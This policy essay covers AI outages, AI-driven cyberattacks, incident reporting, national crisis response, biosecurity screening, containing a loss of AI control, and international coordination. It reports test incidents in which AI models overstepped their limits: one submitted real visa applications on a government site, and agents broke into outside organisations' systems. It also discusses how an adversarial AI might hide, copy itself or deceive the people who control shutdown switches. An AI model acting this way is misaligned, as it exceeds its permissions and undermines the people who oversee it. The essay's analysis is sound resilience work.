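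AI services have had similar failures on a smaller scale. In June 2025 a routine update disconnected many of the servers that run OpenAI's models. OpenAI reported that, at the worst point, about 35% of ChatGPT requests and about 25% of requests from other companies' software failed.

These figures measure the service but not the harm to its users. When Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky studied the effect on users by comparing programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. Experienced Italian programmers became less productive at routine tasks, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. Losing AI for a few days was therefore not a disaster for this group in 2023, but that is weak evidence about an organisation that has since rebuilt its work around AI agents.

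Using two AI suppliers helps if they fail separately. Suppose each is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both will be down together for only about 13 minutes a year. But if both also rely on a network company that is down 0.1% of the time, that figure rises to about nine hours. In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude at the same time.

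A second supplier also costs money, because the hospital has to test another model and keep its instructions up to date. For a few vital functions, a less capable open-weight model on the hospital's own computers may be a better backup, since it can work without an internet connection. For the other functions, trained people with paper forms may be enough.

A rehearsal then shows whether the arrangements work together. After making sure that no patient's care depends on the main AI service, managers could block access to it for an afternoon without warning most staff. They should record how long people take to notice, who decides to switch to the fallback and how much work gets done. The hospital should also practise switching back, because staff may have to enter hundreds of paper records before the AI can use them.

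### Critical infrastructure

A failure at a power or water company affects far more people than a failure at most other organisations that use AI. In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguished the risk that such a company's own AI fails or contains weaknesses from the risk that attackers use AI against it. Installing AI to detect attackers reduces the risk from attacks but may increase the risk from the company's own AI.

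In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone is making it safe. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The consequences could be worse this time. When an AI model fails at a bank, a customer might get an unnecessary fraud alert, but a failure in a utility's control system could cut off electricity or water.

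The dependence is also mutual. Electricity grids increasingly use AI, while the data centres that run the AI need electricity, water and telecommunications. Suppose a grid operator relies on a cloud-based AI to plan its restart after a blackout. If the blackout outlasts the data centre's backup fuel, the operator will lose the AI it needs to plan the restart, and the data centre will have no power until the grid restarts. Similarly, after Hurricane Sandy, repair crews needed petrol from stations that couldn't pump it until the crews restored their power.

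Pendleton and colleagues are also concerned that a handful of companies supply so much of the technology. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that a single attack on AI companies or their computing could spread across several industries, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026).

The Carnegie paper adds that as AI replaces workers, fewer people will be able to step in when it fails. Suppose a town's water towers hold enough for 12 hours. If engineers can run the pumps by hand at 70% of normal output, the towers have to supply only the missing 30%, so they last 40 hours (12 ÷ 0.3). If the town has dismissed those engineers and nobody else can run the pumps, it has only 12 hours, though the dismissals might look like a saving for years before a failure lasts that long.

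Pendleton and colleagues draw on established practice for introducing new technology safely and address their recommendations to federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies. They want action now, while heavy investment in AI can help pay for it and before changing course becomes too expensive. In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky recommends mapping, strengthening and stress-testing the systems that make AI possible so that the failure of one component doesn't bring down the rest.

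*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, by an industry group called the OT Cyber Coalition, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration on operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps. It calls for stronger basic security and for making it easier to use AI to defend these systems. The group consulted nearly 70 people at four roundtables, so its proposals reflect informed opinion rather than trials of what works.

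The case for fallbacks partly supports both sets of proposals, but a water company needs more specific instructions. It could let AI recommend how much chlorine to add while a separate device, which the AI can't alter, keeps the dose within safe limits. It could also require a person to approve any unusual change, and have engineers run the plant by hand several times a year. These precautions would help whether the AI made a mistake or an attacker had taken control of it.

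### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. As Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, criminals were combining software meant for testing an organisation's own defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one such tool, Artex, which was reportedly also used in an attack on the European Commission.

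The NCSC found that the attackers weren't exploiting any new kind of weakness, and that standard good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. AI agents searched more thoroughly and without pause. In minutes, they could find a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. They also made a lot of "noise" on the network, so an organisation monitoring it could easily detect them.

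Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that, over the summer, models from four leading developers reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Fixing basic security weaknesses is therefore worthwhile, even against leading developers' models.

This is only partly reassuring, because the NCSC can study only the attacks it hears about, and it is less likely to hear about quiet ones. Its finding is also a judgement by specialists, not a comparison between organisations that followed good practice and similar ones that didn't. The attackers were also mostly using cheap models, which are less capable than the best ones. In December the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in frontier AI changes the risks for all organisations.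 Even if good practice stops nearly all of this autumn's attacks, it may stop a smaller share of next autumn's.

### Why known measures go unused

Many organisations neglect good practice even though it works well, partly because neglect used to be fairly safe. Suppose a hospital has 20 known weaknesses and a human attacker has a 1% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%. If an AI agent has a 20% chance of finding each, the total rises to 1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99%. If the hospital fixes 18 of the 20, the agent still has a 36% chance of finding at least one of the remaining two. Managers who learned from experience that a few weaknesses didn't matter can no longer rely on that experience.

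Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, similarly said that organisations had tolerated vulnerabilities "for far too long". Money is part of the problem. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. Replacing an old system is expensive, and nobody sees the benefit when the replacement prevents an attack. Much of the loss from an attack may also fall on other people, as with the electricity company that leaves its control systems connected.

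The amount of work is growing as well. Large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the developers of Linux, which runs many of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand in one month, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. A hospital with two technicians can't test every fix on every scanner. It has to start with the machines that attackers can reach from the internet and separate the others from the network until it can deal with them.

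AI could do some of this work, but defenders can't use it as freely as attackers can. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, cites the security researcher Halvar Flake's view that attack is a technical problem while defence is a political one. An attacker loses little if their agent crashes a server. If a hospital's own agent crashes the server, the hospital may have to cancel operations, so several departments will want a say before anyone deploys the agent. Chismon expects this difference to favour attackers at least in the short term.

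Some organisations also have good plans that they can't carry out. The Payne Institute's *Managing the AI Future* describes an "institutional mirage", in which a public body appears to govern its AI but depends on staff and infrastructure that are among the first to fail under stress. For example, a hospital may require a doctor to review every AI decision but have no doctors to spare during an outbreak. Its managers could find this out beforehand by rehearsing on a day when the hospital is already short of staff, with extra people ready to take over if patients are at risk.

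## Preparing a country to detect, respond and recover

A hospital can rehearse its own outage, but it can't tell whether fifty other hospitals have just lost the same service, and it can't make a supplier stop an update. National government needs to be able to do both. It needs to assess risks in advance, notice incidents, put someone in charge with the power to act, restore services and learn from what happened. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says governments need situational awareness, policy agility and incident response for AI.

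### Putting AI in the national risk assessment

Many governments keep a national risk assessment, which lists possible emergencies and estimates how likely and harmful each would be. Departments use it to decide what to stockpile and rehearse, so a threat that isn't on the list may get no money.

A national risk register can give AI its own entry or adjust its other entries to account for AI. Britain's 2023 National Risk Register treated AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem that it described but didn't score, unlike emergencies such as a pandemic. A separate entry makes someone responsible for the subject, but planners can't tell from it what to buy. Adjusting the other entries is more practical, though the scores may not reflect small changes. The British scale puts everything with a 1% to 5% chance in the same band, so if AI doubled the chance of a major attack on the power grid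 from 2% to 4%, the score would stay the same.

A country could list AI in its national risk register both as a separate risk and as a factor in existing ones. Loss of control over AI needs its own entry because it has no older equivalent. In the existing entries for cyberattacks and outbreaks, assessors could record how AI changes the number of attempts, their chance of success and the damage they cause.

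Governments should also prepare for more than one scenario. The public inquiry into Britain's handling of Covid-19 concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because it had planned mainly for influenza. A government that rehearses only a sudden attack on the power grid could make the same mistake with AI.

### From a company's report to a government decision

Often only the developer can see that its AI has done something wrong. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a 2026 test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them.

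*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. The next day, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm.

The government therefore took about a day to respond, and Anthropic took at most a few weeks to report what it had found. But more than four months passed between the first application and its discovery. A strict reporting deadline wouldn't have shortened that delay, because such deadlines usually start when the company finds out.

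An incident report protects people only if six steps succeed. The company has to notice the incident and decide that it is reportable. Officials have to understand the report and get it to someone with the power to act, who then has to make a decision and warn others at risk. If each step works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole process works only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

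Companies can miss incidents even when looking for them. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and broken into three organisations' systems. SecurityWeek reports that this review had missed a batch of transcripts. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while compiling material for METR, an independent evaluator investigating the first three, so the outside investigation was useful even before METR published anything.

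The next obstacle is the definition of a reportable incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Californian officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the incident reportable under EU law but warns that future ones may not be. A threshold based only on damage will miss some of the most useful warnings, because an incident that does little damage can still reveal a dangerous weakness.

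Officials may also be unable to judge a report without the developer's help, as ministers found in the European exercises with the fictional FlowGPT. They need specialists who can question the developer and, ideally, repeat the test.

Fear of punishment can also distort reports. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. By contrast, one of the Super Intelligence Force's leaders also runs the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court. A government could require companies to report serious incidents, penalize those that hide them, and provide a protected channel for reporting near misses.

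A country shouldn't rely on AI developers alone to detect AI incidents. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and companies that AI agents had broken into, as well as from AI firms. If a hospital's AI agent starts changing drug orders, a nurse there should also be able to report it to someone outside the hospital.

### Putting someone in charge

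At the start of a crisis, nobody may know whether the cause is a criminal, a foreign state, a faulty update or an AI acting by itself. A government that chooses who leads the response according to the cause will lose time arguing about what the cause is. Choosing according to the type of harm makes more sense. If the electricity fails, the energy ministry restores it whatever the cause, while a separate technical team investigates and a central office settles conflicts between departments.

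The trigger for activating a national crisis centre also has to be clear in advance. For example, a country might activate its centre if vital services in two regions fail within 24 hours and nobody can find a local explanation. Some activations would be unnecessary, but standing the centre down does far less harm than starting it a day late.

The person in charge might need to disconnect a network, make a company suspend a model or direct fuel to hospitals. Ordinary law allows some of these actions, and emergency law can fill some of the gaps. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations when existing law is too weak or too slow. In the United States, the president can declare a national emergency without Congress's approval, which makes powers in more than a hundred laws available. One of these laws lets the president close or take over communications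 networks during a war or the threat of one.

Legislators wrote these laws before general-purpose AI existed. A minister may have no clear way to make a foreign company switch off a model that runs on computers abroad. The country could block access to the model, but that would also cut off every hospital and utility that depends on it. Emergency planners therefore need to know which services depend on a model before they consider blocking it.

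### Restoring services and learning

A national plan should give each vital service a restoration time that includes the time needed to restore everything it depends on. Suppose engineers need 12 hours to restore electricity, and the water company then needs another 8 to restore pressure. A hospital with 16 hours of stored water will run out 4 hours before the taps work again, a shortfall its managers would miss if they considered only the power cut.

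Learning from an incident requires an investigator who is independent of the organisations involved. GovAI reports that investigations of recent AI incidents were voluntary and limited in scope, and that EU rules don't require external investigations. One model was the US Cyber Safety Review Board, which began examining major cyber incidents in 2022 and published its findings. The government dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

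The lessons can be ordinary. Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that badly built test environments caused that year's testing incidents, rather than models outwitting their testers, and that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented them. If he is right, an investigator who published the first case in detail might have helped other companies avoid the same mistake. Anthropic has since promised to regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it reports and when. This could also help other companies, although Anthropic sets those criteria itself.

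### A cyberattack: Estonia's doctrine

In 2007, junk traffic overwhelmed the websites of Estonia's banks, newspapers and ministries. In June 2026, a group of Estonian officials, bankers, engineers and academics published a cyber defence doctrine that draws on the country's experience since then. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that a country can no longer hope to match what attackers spend. Attackers can use AI to search for targets, write phishing messages and build exploits all at once, while defenders' work grows with every system they protect.

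Defenders also have less time. In 2018–19, attackers took about two months on average to exploit a software flaw after it became public. By 2023 the average was five days, and some attacks now come before the flaw is public.

The doctrine aims to make attacks "non-decisive", so that an incident doesn't grow into a crisis or paralyse the country. It doesn't promise to keep every attacker out. Its six policies are listed in the order a state should adopt them. The hospital examples are illustrative.

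| Policy | Reasoning | What it could mean for a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Designate the minimum viable state | A country can't protect everything equally | Ambulance dispatchers practise with radios and paper |
| Harden the "trust backbone" | Many services rely on the same few digital systems | Doctors can still prove who they are when signing prescriptions |
| Enforce a security baseline | Weak systems make attacks cheap | A regulator can make an unsafe booking system switch to its fallback |
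| Defend at machine speed, lawfully | Attackers may need only hours | Defenders already have permission to isolate an infected network at night |
| Mobilise the whole country | Full-time specialists are too few for a large attack | Reservists and students help rebuild computers |
| Tell the truth first | Many attacks aim to destroy public trust | The ministry announces a breach before the attackers do |

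The minimum viable state is the handful of functions whose loss would harm life, the financial system, public order or the workings of the state. Each needs a fallback that people have rehearsed. Choosing the functions is difficult because every ministry will want its own services included, and including everything would set no priorities. Even a short list depends on many systems. Ambulance dispatch, for example, needs telephones and maps, and both need electricity.

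An earlier Estonian crisis illustrates several of the policies. On 30 August 2017, researchers told the government about a flaw in the chips of about 750,000 national identity cards, which Estonians use to sign documents and reach public services. The prime minister announced the problem six days later, although nobody knew of any attack. In November, the government suspended the affected cards' digital certificates until their owners updated them, but many people could identify themselves by mobile phone instead.

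Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in Luxembourg, which would help it restore services if an attacker destroyed the originals.

The doctrine is based on the reasoning and experience of people who include the officials responsible for cyber defence. Nobody has compared countries that follow it with similar ones that don't. Some of it also suits a small country better. Estonia has about 1.4 million people and a single national system of digital identity, while a large federal country may have to negotiate with dozens of states, each with its own systems.

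Machine-speed defence is probably the most difficult policy. Raieste and colleagues want defenders to have legal authority "granted in advance and reviewable after the fact". But if software wrongly isolates a hospital's network and operations are cancelled, a review the next month can't undo that. Automatic isolation is therefore safest where staff have already rehearsed working without the network, which is one reason to designate the minimum viable state first.

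### A biological attack

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, covers prevention, detection, attribution, response and resilience. It warns that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and automated laboratories are giving many more people abilities that only state weapons programmes once had.

One way to stop an attacker is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A supplier can compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Screening works only if suppliers do it well. In 2023, MIT researchers, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them.

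AI can also help an attacker disguise a sequence. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI tools to redesign dangerous proteins and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. After its makers improved the software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The remaining 3% could still be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

The law on screening has large gaps, and until every major supplier has to screen, an attacker can look for one that doesn't. A 2024 American framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, which left out purely private buyers. In May 2025 an executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and they missed the deadline. Britain's guidance, from October 2024, was voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. In August 2026, Sherwood-Randall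 and colleagues devoted an appendix to legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI.

If prevention fails, earlier detection lets the response start while the outbreak is smaller. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found nine days earlier is an eighth of the size. After British scientists repeatedly found poliovirus in London's sewage in 2022, the government offered a booster to every child in the city aged one to nine, and no case of paralysis followed. But polio was a known virus with an existing vaccine, so officials knew what to look for and what to do. To find an engineered virus, laboratories would have to read genetic material in samples without knowing what they were looking for.

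Sherwood-Randall and colleagues treat attribution, the work of finding out who was responsible, as a form of deterrence, but fear of being caught won't deter an attacker who expects to die. Attribution can also take years. After someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and politicians in 2001, the FBI took until 2008 to name its suspect. In 2011 a panel of scientists concluded that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax came from. Health officials should therefore start treating and protecting people before investigators know whether an outbreak was deliberate.

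Medical countermeasures are the drugs, vaccines and tests for a biological threat. CEPI, an international vaccine coalition, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat, about a third of the time it took for Covid-19. But 100 infections that doubled every three days would grow to more than 100,000 in a month, so masks, ventilation and tests have to slow the spread until a vaccine is available. In March 2020, American officials estimated that the national stockpile held about 1% of the respirator masks the country would need in a full pandemic.

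Factories can increase production if they have the materials. The Belfer report therefore covers private industry and supply chains, and discusses the Defense Production Act, which lets the US president put government orders ahead of other customers'. A government could sign contracts now that pay manufacturers to keep spare production lines ready.

### An AI system outside human control

Countries have far less experience with AI that escapes control. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (May 2026) uses the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. A response plan can help only if control can still be regained. For cases where it can't, Gruetzemacher wants countries to change conditions beforehand so that regaining control becomes possible.

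He separates accidents from adversarial cases. In an accident, AI systems might interact so fast that people can't intervene, but the problem stops once something breaks the connection between them. An adversarial system actively works against attempts to stop it. Gruetzemacher proposes three classes of containment measure for each:

| Class | Accidental loss of control | Adversarial loss of control |
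|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic switches stop or isolate the system | Defenders watch more closely and isolate particular systems |
| 1 | Regulators order national shutdowns or divide networks | Governments cut off networks or computing power |
| 2 | Several countries shut down or disconnect shared infrastructure | Governments shut down power or production, accepting terrible damage to prevent something worse |

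The measures for accidents work like the circuit-breakers on stock exchanges, which automatically halt trading after a sharp fall and let it resume soon afterwards. Gruetzemacher thinks countries can put these measures in place now with little political difficulty. The measures for adversarial cases need deliberate decisions at the highest level, with checks before each escalation.

Containment only stops the AI system from operating freely. The next step, threat neutralisation, is to remove the system before relaxing restrictions, because a hidden copy could start again once the networks are back. Recovery then has to restore services and normal government.

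Under the harshest measures, a government would use its emergency powers to shut off its own country's power, payments and communications. In April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity, and engineers restored most of it within a day. A deliberate shutdown could last much longer, because restoring power too early might also restart the AI. Gruetzemacher gives priority to food, medicines and backup power for this reason.

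Being able to endure a shutdown also makes it easier to order one in time. Suppose *L* is the loss a shutdown would prevent if it worked, *C* is the damage the shutdown itself would do, and *e* is its chance of working. It is worthwhile if the probability that the threat is real is greater than:

**C / (e × L)**

If *L* is $1 trillion, *C* is $20 billion and *e* is 50%, leaders should act once they think the threat is more than 4% likely to be real. If better preparation cuts *C* to $5 billion, that threshold falls to 1%. These numbers are illustrative, and no dollar figure can capture a permanent loss of control. But the reasoning supports Gruetzemacher's view that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know the country can survive it.

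One objection is that a highly capable system would win before anyone reacted. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that some incidents could move faster than people can make decisions. Suppose a system's copies double every 4 hours, and a government needs 6 hours to notice, 12 to decide and 6 to act. After 24 hours, there are 64 times as many copies. If leaders have made the decision in advance, the response takes 12 hours and there are 8 times as many, which is better but may still be too many. A very capable system might also hide until it no longer needed to hurry.

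Gruetzemacher proposes relying on physical and mathematical limits that intelligence can't overcome. For example, people could control a power station with a switch that no computer can reach. This is the strongest part of his case, but a person has to operate the switch, and an AI might persuade or deceive them. Copies in another country would also be out of reach.

He also suggests that visible preparations might deter an AI from trying to take control. This is speculative because it assumes the AI weighs its chances and judges the preparations correctly. The AI could also study any published plan.

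So the objection is convincing for the most capable systems imaginable, but much less so for the systems likely to cause trouble first. The developer of the model that filed visa applications didn't notice for months that it was doing so, even though nobody has suggested that the model was trying to take over anything. Better detection and automatic switches would help with incidents like that. The same preparations would be useful in a cyberattack or a long blackout, so the money wouldn't be wasted even if an AI never escaped.

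### Britain, the United States and Estonia compared

All three countries spread this work across several bodies. In December 2026 the main arrangements were:

| Task | United Kingdom | United States | Estonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a national emergency | Ministers' crisis committee, COBR, with a lead department for each risk | The White House, with different departments leading for different sectors | The government, with a lead institution for each kind of emergency |
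| Handling cyber incidents | National Cyber Security Centre | CISA, with the NSA and other agencies | National cyber security centre in the Information System Authority |
| Receiving reports from AI developers | Mainly voluntary cooperation with the AI Security Institute | A federal system that the Super Intelligence Force is designing, alongside state laws | EU rules |
| Using emergency powers | Ministers act, and Parliament must approve | The president acts alone | The government can declare an emergency situation, as it did for Covid-19 |

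Britain has a well-established way of choosing who leads the response to an emergency, and its AI Security Institute can assess for itself what a model can do. It is less clear who is responsible when the emergency is the AI itself. Gruetzemacher cites work by Shane, Moulange and Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience on gaps in how the British government would govern loss of control over AI.

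The United States has the great advantage that most leading developers are American, but its arrangements are new and crowded. In June the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order, gave the Treasury, the NSA (an intelligence agency) and CISA (the civilian cyber agency) joint work on deploying frontier models securely. A month later, Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported on a group in which AI developers and essential services would share information about vulnerabilities. The Treasury also has its own office for coordinating responses to incidents in the financial sector, according to horizonlaunchpad, in *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*

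President Trump added the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force and leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. It is meant to consult widely, including with operators of critical infrastructure (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

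The Super Intelligence Force's main job on incidents is to build a reporting system. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Michael will design it to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, lists the report's subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. The meeting began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI.

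The Force's authority is uncertain. It told companies that reporting is "not optional". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes this as a rare attempt by this administration to exert more power over them. But Curi and colleagues found no stated penalty for companies that don't report, and participants at the first meeting didn't discuss new laws or rules. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary incident practices. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

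The Force's announced tasks also concern policy and early warning more than running a response. A hospital that lost its systems would still need help from CISA and the health department. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), published before the Force existed, argued that the administration had gutted agencies and so undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI risks. Faster reporting won't help much if the agencies receiving the warnings have too few people to act on them.

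Of the three, Estonia has the most coherent plan for cyberattacks, partly because the officials who would carry it out helped write it. It also has a volunteer cyber unit in its defence league. But it has far less influence over the leading AI developers, so it depends on the EU and its allies for early warning about those developers' models.

### Preventing abuse

Governments could abuse a power to disconnect networks. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, many of them during protests, conflicts or elections. A government that wanted to silence its opponents could claim that an AI was spreading through the network, and outsiders might struggle to disprove this.

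Time limits and outside approval make emergency powers harder to abuse. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. The regulations also can't ban strikes. The United States has weaker checks. If the president vetoes a resolution to end a national emergency, Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to override the veto. Some members of Congress have proposed ending emergencies after 30 days unless Congress votes to continue them.

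The Estonian approach of granting authority in advance and reviewing its use later suits actions that can't wait even seven days, but the authority has to be narrow. For example, a law could let defenders isolate infected machines for 48 hours without letting them read messages or block news sites. Every use of the authority should leave a record that defenders can't alter, and a judge or another independent reviewer should see the evidence even if it is secret.

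Data collected for monitoring can also be used for other purposes. Singapore's government told people that data from its Covid-19 contact-tracing app would be used only for contact tracing, then disclosed in January 2021 that the police could obtain it for criminal investigations. After public criticism, it passed a law limiting police use of the data to investigations of serious crimes. After a broken promise like this, fewer people may agree to take part in monitoring during the next emergency.

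Incident reports raise a similar problem because they may contain users' private conversations with an AI. The Super Intelligence Force's chair runs the country's intelligence services, so the reporting system needs firm rules on what officials may keep and who else may see it. Companies could remove names before sending a report, and officials could ask for the names only when they need to warn a victim. Some monitoring needs no names, such as testing a whole district's sewage for a virus.

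## Coordinating between countries

Even Estonia, with its coherent plan for cyberattacks, depends on its allies for warnings about models developed elsewhere. A country can't respond to an incident that only a foreign government knows about. It can't stop an attacker from buying materials or renting computers in a place with weaker rules, and it may have too few incidents of its own to learn much from. Countries therefore have to warn each other, close the gaps between their rules that attackers can exploit, and share evidence. They also have to help states with little capacity, because an attack or outbreak that one state can't contain may spread to others.

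Some of these tasks need only one country to do them well. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called the results "best-shot" public goods in 1983. If one laboratory works out how to stop a rogue agent, every country can use the answer. Other tasks produce "weakest-link" goods, like a sea wall around an island, which protects everyone only as well as its lowest stretch does.

### The weakest link in DNA screening

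Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a weakest-link task because customers can buy from abroad. Suppose 50 suppliers would deliver to an attacker, and those that screen never make a mistake. The attacker's chance of getting a dangerous sequence then depends on how many suppliers don't screen and whether the attacker knows which ones they are:

| Suppliers that don't screen | Attacker knows which they are | Attacker tries three at random |
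|---|---|---|
| 10 of 50 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 of 50 | 100% | 6% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

If nine out of ten gene synthesis companies screen their orders, this helps a great deal against an ignorant attacker but not at all against one who knows to order from the tenth. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members screen voluntarily, has said that they account for about 80% of the world's capacity. That share overstates the protection they provide, because a well-informed attacker can look for a company that doesn't screen.

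An attacker can also split an order between two careful suppliers, so that neither sees the whole sequence. Only a shared record of orders would reveal this, and suppliers are reluctant to contribute to one because it would show what their customers are working on. A shared list of refused orders would be less sensitive, and could help the police find someone who was trying one supplier after another.

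Other countries have some influence over a supplier whose own government won't act. They can make screening cheaper, as the Geneva non-profit IBBIS does by giving away screening software. They can also ban their laboratories from buying from suppliers that don't screen. Those suppliers would lose foreign customers, but the ban wouldn't affect suppliers that sell only at home.

### What the existing bodies can do

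Several international bodies now work on AI, but they mostly gather evidence and hold discussions. The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts. Its mandate covers only non-military AI, and it is meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

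The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva, was scheduled for a few days later. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety. The panel warned that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act.

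The UN Scientific Panel on AI's first brief on a specific incident dealt with the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the findings on 21 September. This was more than six weeks after the break-in, which is quick for a scientific assessment but far too slow for a warning. The panel concluded that a local failure could spread across national borders, and that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

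In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel's preliminary report defines AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it. He acknowledges that the report attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. The definition could still matter if governments copy it into reporting rules, because those rules must specify who has to report.

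Government AI institutes do more practical work. Nine countries and the EU founded an international network of these institutes in 2024. The founders included Kenya but not China. The network changed its name in 2025 to refer to measurement and evaluation instead of safety. Its members have tested models together in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. A country would struggle to get this information by itself if few developers test in its language.

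The summit series brings in political leaders. The United States and China both signed the declaration at Bletchley Park in 2023. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the next summit, in Paris. India hosted the 2026 summit, and Switzerland plans to host one in 2027.

| Body | Useful for | What it can't do |
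|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | A common account of the research | Recommend policies or inspect a developer |
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | Evidence for all UN members, including on single incidents | Make companies hand over data |
| UN Global Dialogue | Giving every government a hearing | Make binding rules |
| Network of AI institutes | Joint tests and better methods | Block a release |
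| AI summits | Public promises by leaders and companies | Enforce the promises |

None of these bodies has staff on duty day and night to pass on an urgent warning about AI.

### The Singapore Consensus

Developers from rival countries can still agree on research priorities. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Huawei and Alibaba who took part as individuals. The 2025 edition covered risk assessment, development and control. The July 2026 edition added societal resilience because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough.

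One priority is to monitor AI agents, which now deal with each other online while people know little about what they do. The contributors want researchers to find ways of monitoring the companies that supply agents' computing power, develop identities and reputation systems for agents, and work out where people can best intervene. For example, if one agent made thousands of fake bookings at a hospital, the hospital could use the agent's identity to find out who ran it. But attackers can evade most of these methods, and some popular agent systems already ignore the files that websites use to keep automated visitors out.

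Another is to find out how developers use AI internally. They use their most capable models themselves before anyone else can, without external oversight, and increasingly rely on them to build new models and check their safety. Casper and Mindermann list several things to measure:

- how research work is divided between people and AI
- how often AI subverts the controls on it
- whether automated safety work keeps pace with automated work on capabilities

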